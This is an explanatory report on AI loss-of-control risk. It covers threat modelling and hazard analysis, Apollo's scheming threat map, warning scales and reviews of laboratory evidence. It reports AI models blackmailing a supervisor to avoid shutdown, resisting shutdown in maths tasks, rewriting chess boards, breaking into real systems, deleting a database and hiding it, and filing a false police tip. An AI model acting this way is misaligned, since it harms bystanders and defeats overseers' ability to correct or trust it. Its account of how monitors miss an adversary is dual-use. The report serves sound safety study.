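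A leader who approves whatever the system recommends is no more in control than the person who clicks "approve" on every decision. AI Frontiers doubts that politicians would follow a machine against their own judgement, which seems right, but advice works mostly by shaping that judgement. Kimball warns that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a list of options that leaves out the creative ones. A president may then freely choose the mildest option on the list without ever learning that there were other options.

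### Deceiving states into war

In November 2008, during the terrorist attacks in Mumbai, someone posing as India's foreign minister telephoned Pakistan's president and threatened war. According to Pakistani press reports, Pakistan put its forces on high alert until officials realized the call was a hoax.

AI makes this kind of deception easier to carry out and more convincing. Shanahan describes fake recordings of leaders and disinformation designed to set off the indicators that intelligence agencies watch for signs of an attack. AI-generated images have already fooled leaders of nuclear powers, according to AI Frontiers. If a government or terrorist group directed the deception, it would be misuse, and people would still control the AI even if they lost control of the crisis. If an AI system carried out the deception for its own purposes, nobody would control the system, although both states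 would still command their weapons and would use them in ways that served those purposes.

Turning a scare into a war is much harder than causing the scare. Governments have hotlines, spies, satellites and reasons to doubt bad news, so a deceiver would have to corrupt several sources at once and keep the lies consistent for days. To do this, an AI might have to be better than any human intelligence service. But in a crisis already close to war, one good forgery might be enough to start one.

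### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima, affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty and included no means of checking compliance. According to Jensen and colleagues, all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have now said something similar. US defence legislation for 2025 also calls for a human in the loop.

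Agreement on keeping humans in control is limited. An early draft of an American declaration on military AI said that governments should keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, but the final version did not mention nuclear weapons. "Informing" would have covered warning systems and advice, which pose most of the danger.

By late 2026 the principle was widely accepted but still vague. Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, notes that states have not agreed on what a human in the loop means and have no way to hold each other to it. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February, and in his view the Trump administration has not engaged constructively with Russia or China on a successor. He proposes a binding commitment, regular reports on how armed forces use AI in nuclear operations, and automatic "firebreaks"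 that stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation.

According to AI Frontiers, Biden and Xi agreed so easily because neither would ever have considered the alternative. If so, they gave up little by making the promise, but it could still be useful if a frightened successor were tempted to build another Perimeter. It doesn't address false warnings, bad advice or deception, because in all three a person still makes the decision.

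### Whether nuclear war would end humanity

Even if an AI system did start a nuclear war, some people would probably survive it. RAND examined this in a 2025 study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led it, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They then tried to disprove this by examining three possible means of extinction. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They did not count societal collapse as extinction, since even a few thousand survivors might eventually revive the species.

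The team assumed that an AI could fire every warhead in the world, more than 12,000 in all. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the farmland. Even if the AI aimed at the areas with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. The team concluded that humanity would most likely survive, but climate modellers estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people.

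The team considered pathogens a plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and to leave only 4,000 it would have to kill about 99.99995%. But the researchers thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed close to 100% of people, and that AI could help spread it quickly around the world. The hard part would be reaching communities that isolated themselves.

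**Geoengineering.** Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic that people make each year, could leave nowhere on Earth fit to live in. Ordinary climate change would not do this, since people could move towards the poles. An AI would have to organise the production of these gases without international monitors stopping it.

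The hypothesis therefore held up for nuclear weapons but looks doubtful for the other two. Vermeer stresses that none of the scenarios could happen by accident and that all would be immensely difficult. An AI would need to aim at extinction, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after society had collapsed. He thinks someone could plausibly build such a system, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes halting AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the gases, improving pandemic monitoring, and investing in AI safety research.

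Critics reply that the RAND team studied the wrong order of events, since an AI could take control first and choose what happened to people afterwards. Conquerors rarely kill everyone, because they don't need to. In May 1940 German bombers killed about a thousand people in Rotterdam, and the Dutch army, defending a country of nearly nine million, surrendered within a day. An AI already in control could take centuries to act, and could have people build the factories and robots that would later make them unnecessary. Most of the obstacles RAND identified, such as inspectors, isolated communities and the need for secrecy, depend on somebody still being free to resist.

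The reply is persuasive about those obstacles, but the AI would first have to take control, which would itself be difficult. The Dutch case also favored the attacker, who already had a large army in the country and was winning. Still, an AI that did take control could make the loss permanent without killing anyone. The Dutch got their country back after five years because other countries were still fighting, but a conquered humanity would have no allies.

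## Loss of control as a threat model

RAND's team asked whether an AI could kill everyone and set aside whether it would want to. Security analysts usually ask both questions as part of a threat model, a structured account of what could cause a harm, its abilities and access, the path it could take, and the defences it would face. *Threat modeling*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines the practice as risk assessment that models both the attack on something and its defence.

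Suppose the target is a clinic's patient records. The adversary is a thief who writes convincing emails but cannot break encryption. He has no access to the clinic's computers, but the receptionists' email addresses are public. His path is to trick a receptionist into revealing a password, then use it to reach the database. The defences are a second login step and an alert when anyone downloads more than 50 records. Stronger encryption would be a waste of money against this thief, because he would never have to break it. The threat model would be different for a disgruntled doctor, who already has a password.

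Safety engineers use hazard analysis, which doesn't require an adversary. Thomas (2020), an engineer at MIT, attributes accidents to inadequate control, which can result from software, human error, design errors or flawed assumptions. A presentation from INCOSE, the systems engineers' professional body, mentions a spacecraft whose software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. This is the usual explanation for the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999, when the software probably registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as a touchdown. In that explanation, no part failed and nobody attacked the spacecraft. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) reports that accidents among parts that all work as designed are becoming more common and more important.

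### An intruder or a fault

People use "loss of control" in two ways, often without saying which. Some mean that an AI system hides its aims, much like a dishonest employee. Others mean that a control loop stops working. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, but several of the abilities they list, such as deception and evading oversight, fit the first meaning better.

Whether a team expects random faults or an adversary affects what it looks for. Suppose a monitor catches 99 of every 100 kinds of bad action. A random fault has about a 1% chance of getting past it, but an adversary that has learned which kind the monitor misses will choose that kind every time. A team that expects faults will measure the monitor's error rate, and may trust a clean record that an adversary produced on purpose. A team that expects an adversary will try to beat the monitor, but may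 overlook ordinary failures, such as reviewers who have too much to read.

*Engineering a Safer World*, an essay by a former risk modeller at Britain's AI Security Institute, explains why AI needs both approaches. Its title and much of its method come from a book by Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who treats safety as a property of whole systems, from the machine up to the regulator. The essay argues that AI differs from most machinery because it can "act back" on the people and institutions that oversee it, either on someone's orders or because it is misaligned.

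### Capability, propensity and environment

Bengio and colleagues say that an active loss of control would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. These factors resemble the means, motive and opportunity that detectives look for, although "motive" implies more about a machine's inner life than "propensity" does.

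The capabilities that could let an AI system escape human control include carrying out long plans, deceiving people, predicting what they believe, persuading them, recognising when it is being tested, evading oversight, and making or maintaining copies of itself. A system would need several of these at once, and experts disagree about which combination would be enough.

Active loss of control depends on a system's ability, its propensity to undermine control, and its access. A capable system with that propensity can do little on an isolated computer with no permissions. A capable system that runs a power grid but lacks the propensity will still stop when its operators tell it to. If a system has the propensity and the access but little ability, its operators will probably catch it at the first attempt. Passive loss of control, however, does not require a harmful propensity.

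The three factors are not independent. If they were, and each had a 10% chance of being present, the chance of all three would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But companies want to put their most capable systems where they are most useful, which often means somewhere important. If a capable system had a 90% chance of ending up somewhere important, the chance of all three would be 0.9%, nine times higher. A capable enough system might also obtain access that nobody had given it.

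### What operators can change

Stix and colleagues think that capability and propensity are still too poorly understood to guide policy. Researchers disagree about which capabilities matter, what smaller skills make them up, and at what level they become dangerous. No one knows how to add up the risk from several moderate capabilities either. Stix and colleagues therefore focus on three things that operators can already see and change.

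- **Deployment context** is what the system is for and where it works. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army poses a different risk from one that helps the same army choose targets.
- **Affordances** are the resources and openings through which a system can affect the world, such as an internet connection or an email account.
- **Permissions** are what it has authority to do with them. A system might be able to reach a social media site but have permission only to read posts.

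They advise giving a system only the affordances and permissions its task needs, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege. They would rule out some uses whatever the benefits, including direct control of nuclear weapons. This approach has the great advantage of working even when nobody knows what goals a system has. But they admit that every restriction makes the system less useful, so competition will tend to loosen the restrictions.

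They expect this to lead eventually to the "state of vulnerability" in which one failure could cause a disaster. A capable system that could obtain the necessary access for itself would be enough to create this state. They compare it to sitting on a powder keg that misalignment or a pure malfunction could ignite. For example, when asked about a certain very rare string of characters, some early GPT models explained the word "distribute" instead. That error was harmless in a chatbot, but an equally unexpected one might cause harm in a system that ran a port.

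Nobody could prove in advance that a system would never malfunction while in service, even if it were perfectly aligned, so Stix and colleagues conclude that in a state of vulnerability "every deployment is a roll of the dice". How worrying this is depends on the odds. A 1% chance of a disastrous malfunction each year would mean about a 63% chance over a century, while a 0.1% chance each year would mean just under 10%.

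The argument is stronger for sudden disasters than for lasting ones. Random errors don't make a system resist repair, and a system that confuses its words would probably also make mistakes in planning an escape. A malfunction could black out a continent or fire a missile, but it is harder to see how it could keep people out of power for decades. Stix and colleagues also say that loss of control is implausible without some malfunction, a category in which they include misalignment. That does not hold for gradual replacement, in which every system may work as intended.

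### Examining the loop

Barrett and colleagues start from the control loop. They use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step method that comes from Leveson's work. The example of the employee who supervises an invoice-paying agent can illustrate the steps.

An analyst begins by listing the losses to prevent, such as stolen money, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as an agent that can pay accounts nobody has checked. The next step is to draw the control structure, showing who can give orders to whom and what information comes back. The analyst then considers how each order could go wrong, and Barrett and colleagues give four possibilities:

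| Problem | Example: the supervisor's pause button |
|---|---|
| No action when people need it | She lets the agent go on paying a fraudster |
| Action when nobody needs it | She pauses it on payday after a false alarm, and the staff go unpaid |
| Wrong time | She pauses it an hour after the money has gone |
| Wrong duration | She restarts it before anyone has fixed the fault |

The last step is to find out why each of these might happen. She may fail to pause the agent because she has a bad rule for when to pause it, or because she is mistaken about what it is doing. The log may leave out some payments, or the button may not work. Barrett and colleagues also include the possibility that the AI has goals of its own and obeys only orders that don't interfere with them. Hazard analysis can therefore treat an adversary as one cause among many. Barrett and colleagues expect problems of timing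 and duration to be especially hard to solve, because AI can act much faster than people.

Analysts can use STPA early in a design or on a system already in service, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). Barrett and colleagues applied it only to a simple arrangement in which people control a running process that contains AI. They did not cover groups of agents, systems that modify themselves, or malicious people, and they don't promise that the method finds every hazard. It is unclear whether STPA would work for a superintelligence. If no control structure could hold such a system, the analysis might at least reveal this before anyone built the system.

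### A worked example: AI that does AI research

Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes how a misaligned AI system that helps build a new model could pass on its misalignment, causing a company to lose control of the new model.

Apollo sets three conditions: the company uses the system for AI research, the system is highly capable, and the system is misaligned and prone to scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The table shows what these conditions imply for each part of a threat model.

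| Part | What would have to be true | What would make it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | The system has unintended goals and hides them | Training that prevents such goals, or tests that reveal them |
| Abilities | It can do much of the research, and can influence the results without people noticing | Reviewers who understand the work well enough to spot a problem |
| Access | It can affect the data, code or tests that shape the next model | Separate systems and permissions for building a model and for judging it |
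| Target | The successor's goals, and the developer's ability to correct them | A trusted earlier version to which the company can return |
| Path | The flaw survives into the successor, and the company gives that model more responsibility | A fresh examination of each model before it does any research |
| Defences | Monitoring, human review and outside testing all miss the problem, or find it too late | Checks that do not share the same weakness |

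The condition about use is already met. The capability condition is less demanding than it sounds, because Apollo does not assume that the system could do everything perfectly or undetected. The condition about scheming is the uncertain one. A scheming system tries to hide that it is scheming, so a company might use one for research without knowing it.

Finding a flaw in a model too late could be as bad as missing it. Suppose a thorough examination takes three months, but the company starts using each new model to develop the next one after two months. By the time the examiners find a flaw, the model has had a month to influence its successor. The company must then check both the model and everything it has worked on.

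Apollo's map covers only cases in which an AI system carries out the harmful actions without human help. It leaves out an engineer who deliberately gives a model bad goals, and a company whose researchers gradually stop understanding their own work even though every model is honest. Hazard analysis would cover the company. *Engineering a Safer World* points out that automating research leaves fewer people who might question a decision or blow the whistle, which weakens oversight even if no AI system is trying to evade it.

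### Warning levels

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that American intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to anticipate threats such as missile launches. An "indicator" is a behaviour that would be a warning sign if it occurred, and an "indication" is evidence that it has occurred. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, they propose seven indicators:

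- scheming
- manipulation, especially of vulnerable users
- deception
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown
- acquiring resources without authorisation
- goal misgeneralisation, which means competently pursuing the wrong goal
- drift, in which a system's alignment gradually gets worse

They combine these into a scale, modelled partly on Britain's terrorism threat levels:

| Level | Main criteria |
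|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across different uses, or two or more indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fail, correction does not work, and harm occurs at scale |

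Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, and their examples show how hard it would be to choose one. One example is the coding agent that deleted a production database and generated fake records that hid the damage. They see three indicators in this case: deception, self-preservation and scheming. Together with the concealment and the harm, these meet most of the criteria for Level 4. But it was a single, quickly contained incident, which suggests Level 2, and the scale does not specify how many criteria a level requires. Stix and colleagues put the same incident below loss of control.

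The scale also counts incidents without adjusting for how much people use AI systems. If people had a billion conversations a day with AI systems, a behaviour that occurred once in ten million conversations would turn up 100 times a day. That might look like a consistent pattern even if the behaviour was getting rarer. The level could also rise simply because more people were looking. Incident counts would be more informative alongside figures for total use.

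### Thresholds at two companies

Companies use threat models to decide in advance which capabilities call for extra precautions. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers misuse in one section and "Machine Learning R&D and Misalignment" in another. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the version published in April 2026, explains that the framework relies on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes further measures. Each has its own approach to reducing the risk and a recommended level of security.

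Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, provides for risk reports and their review by outside experts. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes two relevant thresholds in an earlier version of the policy. When a model reaches the threshold for "high-stakes sabotage", Anthropic promises to give details of the model's capabilities and of how it monitors them. At the threshold for automated research, it promises to pursue the relevant goals in a published safety plan. These commitments make the risk easier for outsiders to see, but they are weaker than a promise to stop.

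Choosing what to measure is also hard. Stix and colleagues quote two thresholds for AI research from 2025. Anthropic's was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". One of Google DeepMind's was that a model had already been used to speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates. A company can test for Anthropic's threshold before it relies on a model, but it would know it had crossed Google DeepMind's only afterwards. Neither threshold measures propensity or permissions. Two companies with equally capable models could face very different risks if only one let its model change the tests for the next model.

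### Whether anyone can test the model

Critics can object that loss of control is too vague to test. Misbehavior is a warning sign, but a system that behaves well may be hiding something, so no result would count against the theory. Even people who work on the problem acknowledge some of this vagueness. *Engineering a Safer World* calls the concept "slippery", and Bengio and colleagues list the lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence.

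Good behaviour in tests can be evidence that a system is not scheming, depending on how likely a scheming system would be to fail. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is scheming, that a scheming system would fail one test in five, and that an honest one would always pass. If the tests are independent, ten passes in a row reduce the chance of scheming to about 1%. If a scheming system could recognise every test and behave well enough to pass, the chance would stay at 10%. Researchers can investigate how well systems recognise tests, so the theory can be tested, although the tests may not yet be good enough.

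Other parts of the threat model are easier to check. A company can find out whether a system has permission to edit its own tests, even if the system has never misused that permission. The objection is therefore much weaker against claims about what a system has access to than against claims about how it tends to behave.

### Whether it reads intent into machines

Another objection is that security language treats software as a villain. *Appendix C Glossary of Terms* reproduces NIST's definition of an adversary, which covers individuals, groups, organisations and governments that do harm or intend to. The definition does not list AI systems, yet words such as "scheming" and "manipulation" suggest that they have minds and make plans.

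Bengio and colleagues avoid this problem by using behavioural definitions. They define deception, for instance, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues likewise say that a model can behave differently under observation because its training rewarded it for doing so, without any malicious intent. People already talk about simpler machines in this way. A chess player who says the computer "wants" the centre of the board has a useful way to predict its moves, whatever is going on inside.

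This reply works for abilities but less well for scheming, which Apollo defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. A system might hide its actions because it has a stable goal, or because the situation resembles the many stories about treacherous machines in its training data. Its behavior in a test could be identical in both cases, and a company deciding whether to let the system edit its own tests should be cautious in either. But the difference matters for predicting what the system will do elsewhere, because a system that is only imitating a story may behave well in situations that don't resemble the story.

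## What experiments and incidents show so far

Researchers don't want to wait for an AI system to escape human control to learn whether one could, so they test models in the laboratory for behaviour that would make an escape more likely, such as lying or resisting shutdown. Incidents outside the laboratory provided a second kind of evidence in the summer of 2026, when companies found that their own models had done things on the internet that nobody intended.

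### Nineteen studies, graded

In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues published the first structured attempt to grade the laboratory evidence. They searched published threat models for properties that would help a system escape control, chose eight, and collected 19 influential studies that tested for them. Some studies tested for several properties, so they had 25 pairs of study and property to grade.

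They scored each combination for three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. For example, a model that gives a false answer may be deceiving someone, or it may be wrong. Content validity is whether a test covers enough of what it is meant to measure. A persuasion test with only one short debate leaves out most of the ways people persuade each other. External validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

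Three of the researchers independently scored each kind of validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority score was used. A single "insufficient" made a finding speculative. If at least two of the three scores were "reasonable", the finding made the property highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on the direction of the results. The remaining findings made it weakly plausible or weakly implausible. The researchers then judged each property by the direction of the better studies, and called it speculative if those studies were evenly split.

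| Property | Studies for / against | Verdict | With stricter scoring | With more lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting alone) | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
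| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how people score it) | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

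Uuk and colleagues sum this up by calling loss of control "weakly plausible". The label describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control, which could be high even though the evidence is weak. They did not merge the eight verdicts into an overall score, because nobody has established how the properties combine.

The verdict covers only models available up to mid-2025, which were well out of date by the time it was published. It leaves out passive loss of control, so it doesn't address whether people will come to depend on AI or hand over decisions to it. It mostly concerns what models can do, because there was much less research on what they tend to do. Uuk and colleagues also chose the 19 studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than null ones. They point out that even this favourable selection produced nothing stronger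 than "weakly plausible".

None of the 25 combinations scored "reasonable" for external validity, so a study could reach a "highly" verdict only by scoring well on both other criteria. Only one did. In that study, by researchers at Google DeepMind, models failed tests of situational awareness, so the best evidence in the collection is evidence against one of the dangers. External validity may never improve for the most dangerous abilities, since a responsible laboratory can't release a model to find out whether it would survive on the internet.

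It is probably also the most outdated. In the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.

Verdicts with the same label can rest on very different amounts of evidence. The verdict on strategic deception rests on seven assessments and stays at "weakly plausible" even with stricter scoring. The verdict on goal misgeneralisation rests on one, and Uuk and colleagues suspect that the behaviour in that study may have been mere inconsistency. Autonomous replication is rated speculative because two respectable studies disagree. One reported that models could copy themselves, and the other found that they fell short on some of the tasks replication would require. Neither showed a model keeping copies of itself running without help while finding computing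 power and avoiding detection.

The raters did not agree especially well. Any two of them gave the same score about 73% of the time, but because nearly four in five scores were "caution", they would have agreed about 64% of the time by scoring at random in the same proportions. Still, nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring scores.

### A threat to switch the model off

The best known of the 19 studies is probably *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models access to email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the emails showed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

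These figures are alarming, but it is unclear what they measure. Uuk and colleagues note that the models sometimes reasoned about what was good for the company rather than for themselves. The scenario also gave a model no way to protect its goal except harmful action, so the blackmail may have been problem-solving more than self-preservation. The three raters each gave a different score for whether the experiment measured strategic deception.

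Lynch and colleagues also checked whether Claude Opus 4 had seen through the fiction and was playing along. It blackmailed the supervisor in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This makes it less likely that the model was performing for its testers. It also suggests that good behaviour in a test the model has recognised is weak evidence of how it would behave in a real situation.

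Anthropic has since traced Claude's blackmail threats to internet text in the model's training data that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company says newer models no longer behave this way.

A second experiment, not among the 19, comes closer to testing the prediction from instrumental convergence that capable systems will resist being switched off. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for another problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to keep answering. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

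The models resisted shutdown much less often when the instructions changed. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted 2% of the time, though Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. When the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer much about catastrophe from this. Nothing harmful would have happened if the models had kept running. The evidence comes from one study of one task. Most of the persistent resistance came from one model out of 13. And researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated resistance in three leading models by stating explicitly what the models should do.

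The DeepMind researchers also eliminated the resistance to shutdown by telling the models that a more capable system would replace them. A model that valued its own existence should have resisted harder on learning this. The result fits better with a model that has conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and cannot tell which matters more.

Thorstad is therefore probably right about the cause, but the result is still a practical problem. People usually need an off switch most when something has gone wrong, and they may not have time to word the order carefully or explain it. An off switch that fails because the order was ambiguous is unreliable, even if the machine has no drive to preserve itself.

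### Talking apes and scheming models

In the 1970s several researchers believed they were teaching apes to talk. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", which seemed to show that she could combine words into new meanings. Then Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped his own chimpanzee, Nim, would do the same, reviewed the videos and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

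In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on scheming is repeating these mistakes. They work at Britain's AI Security Institute and want better evidence for the risk because they take it seriously.

Their first complaint is about anecdotes, such as the widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out robots, and falsely told the worker it was blind. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing because the model couldn't.

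Summerfield and colleagues also find that many studies have no proper control condition. In one, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. They presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but it could just as well show that models follow instructions. In another, models played chess against a powerful program, and o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. That result seems solid, but the researchers also counted unexpected moves as cheating, and these may simply have been bad moves. Two of Uuk and colleagues' raters thought the chess study's construct validity was reasonable, and one thought it was insufficient.

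Summerfield and colleagues argue that when a model wavers between finishing a task and shutting down, its behavior sounds sinister only because of the subject. They say the model may be doing the same thing as one that is told to recommend one dessert, learns that another is better, and wavers between them, which would worry nobody.

Researchers who run such experiments accept a good deal of this. Their main reply is that the need for controls depends on the question. Estimating how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use requires them, because it is easy to get almost any behaviour by asking for it. But one clear demonstration may be enough to show that a model can do something difficult. And a single case refutes a developer's claim that its model never blackmails anyone, however contrived the scenario.

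They are less willing to give up words like "deceive" and "pretend". Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, because we learn little about an actor as a person by watching them play a gangster. The reply is that users mostly meet one character, the helpful assistant, so it is reasonable to ask what that character believes and would do.

The reply about controls is correct, and it also limits what we can conclude from the experiments. As with the simulated nuclear crises, a percentage from one scenario is not a general rate. The 96% figure shows that a leading model could blackmail someone and that its safety training did not reliably prevent it, but it does not measure how often this would happen in real workplaces.

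### On the real internet

The incidents of 2026 avoid some of these objections because nobody designed them to make a model look bad. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The first search found that the models had entered the systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

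SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that a wider search found a fourth case, from January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. In the tests, the models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic said the models in the first three cases lacked the filters and monitoring of its released products but had been through their usual safety training.

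One wrong network setting turned an exercise into an attack on a real company, which the model mistook for an imaginary one. The attack was not an attempt to escape, but safety training did not prevent it. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic was most concerned about the recklessness of one model, Claude Mythos 5.

There were four cases in 481 million transcripts, but it would be more informative to count only the runs in which a model was looking for something to attack and could reach a real system. There must be far fewer of those runs, so the rate among them would be much higher.

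On 9 October Anthropic reported more cases, which it considered much less serious. It called most of them "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, one model exploited a flaw in the server to finish its calculation. Another was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form, but it lost the practice version, possibly by closing it, and submitted the real one. A third was supposed to stop before the final step of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

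The case that drew the most attention began at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Claude filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

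The tip was marked as spam, and no investigator saw it. Anthropic took 72 days to notice it, on 28 September, and another 9 to report it to the police, on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable.

Anthropic thinks Claude was producing sample text and not trying to deceive anyone, according to Search Engine Journal. That seems likely, since the task was to make up examples. The harm was slight, and the company could have stopped the model at any moment. But the sensing part of the control loop failed. For ten weeks, the people who could have corrected the system did not know it needed correcting. A more harmful action on the same kind of page might have gone unnoticed for just as long.

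Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that new detection tools blocked every known case when the company tested them. This is limited evidence that the tools will catch future cases, which may look different. The company is also fixing or removing training exercises that rewarded models for getting around the limits of their tools. This last step suggests a simple explanation for persistence, which is that a model learns not to stop if it earns a higher score by finishing.

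Reports like these depend on what companies look for and choose to publish. According to Anderson, OpenAI disclosed in September six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. A company that has disclosed none may have safer models, or it may not have run a search as large as 481 million transcripts.

### Agents in groups

Most experiments test one model at a time, while companies increasingly run agents in large groups. In the Singapore Consensus of July 2026, Bengio and colleagues list adversarial testing of agents that work together as a research priority, and say that researchers are still studying how to manage such groups.

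Tests of single agents would be misleading if agents copied each other's bad habits. Suppose that 2% of agents cheat on a task when they work independently. A group of 256 will contain about five cheats, and a reviewer can deal with them one by one. But if every agent could see a neighbour cheating and 40% copied it, there would be about 100 cheats. Karnofsky's scenario of a revolt by sheer numbers seemed weakest on coordination, because so many systems would have to agree on a plan. Agents that copied each other's shortcuts could start misbehaving together without a plan, although an actual takeover would surely need one.

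### How long agents can work alone

Long tasks are hard for agents because errors accumulate. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of work without a fatal mistake. Its chance of getting through eight hours is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. To have a 90% chance of getting through all eight hours, it would need about a 98.7% chance for each hour. An agent that can notice and repair its own mistakes does much better.

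In February 2026, AI agents were still clearly weak at longer work. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the international report that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, but that leading systems struggled to recover from basic errors in longer tasks. A reader at the time could reasonably have concluded that AI systems were incapable of a long campaign against human control.

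METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In early 2025 it put this length at about 50 minutes for the best public model, and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. If that trend had continued, the length would have reached between five and six hours by October 2026.

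OpenAI's success rates for that month, a little under half on research tasks of two to four hours and about a third on longer ones, are similar. By December 2026 leading agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The half-hour in the February report is for tasks that agents finish reliably, a higher standard than "often", so the figures are not directly comparable, but the report is still out of date on what agents can do.

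The change also makes one of Uuk and colleagues' judgments outdated. They rated agency as only weakly plausible because the studies covered a narrow range of mostly technical tasks, done by models from 2025. The evidence that agents can work alone for long periods is now much better, though the point about range is still partly valid. Finishing a day of programming, with tests that show whether the code works, is different from carrying out a plan over weeks while people try to stop it.

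### Capability, opportunity and propensity

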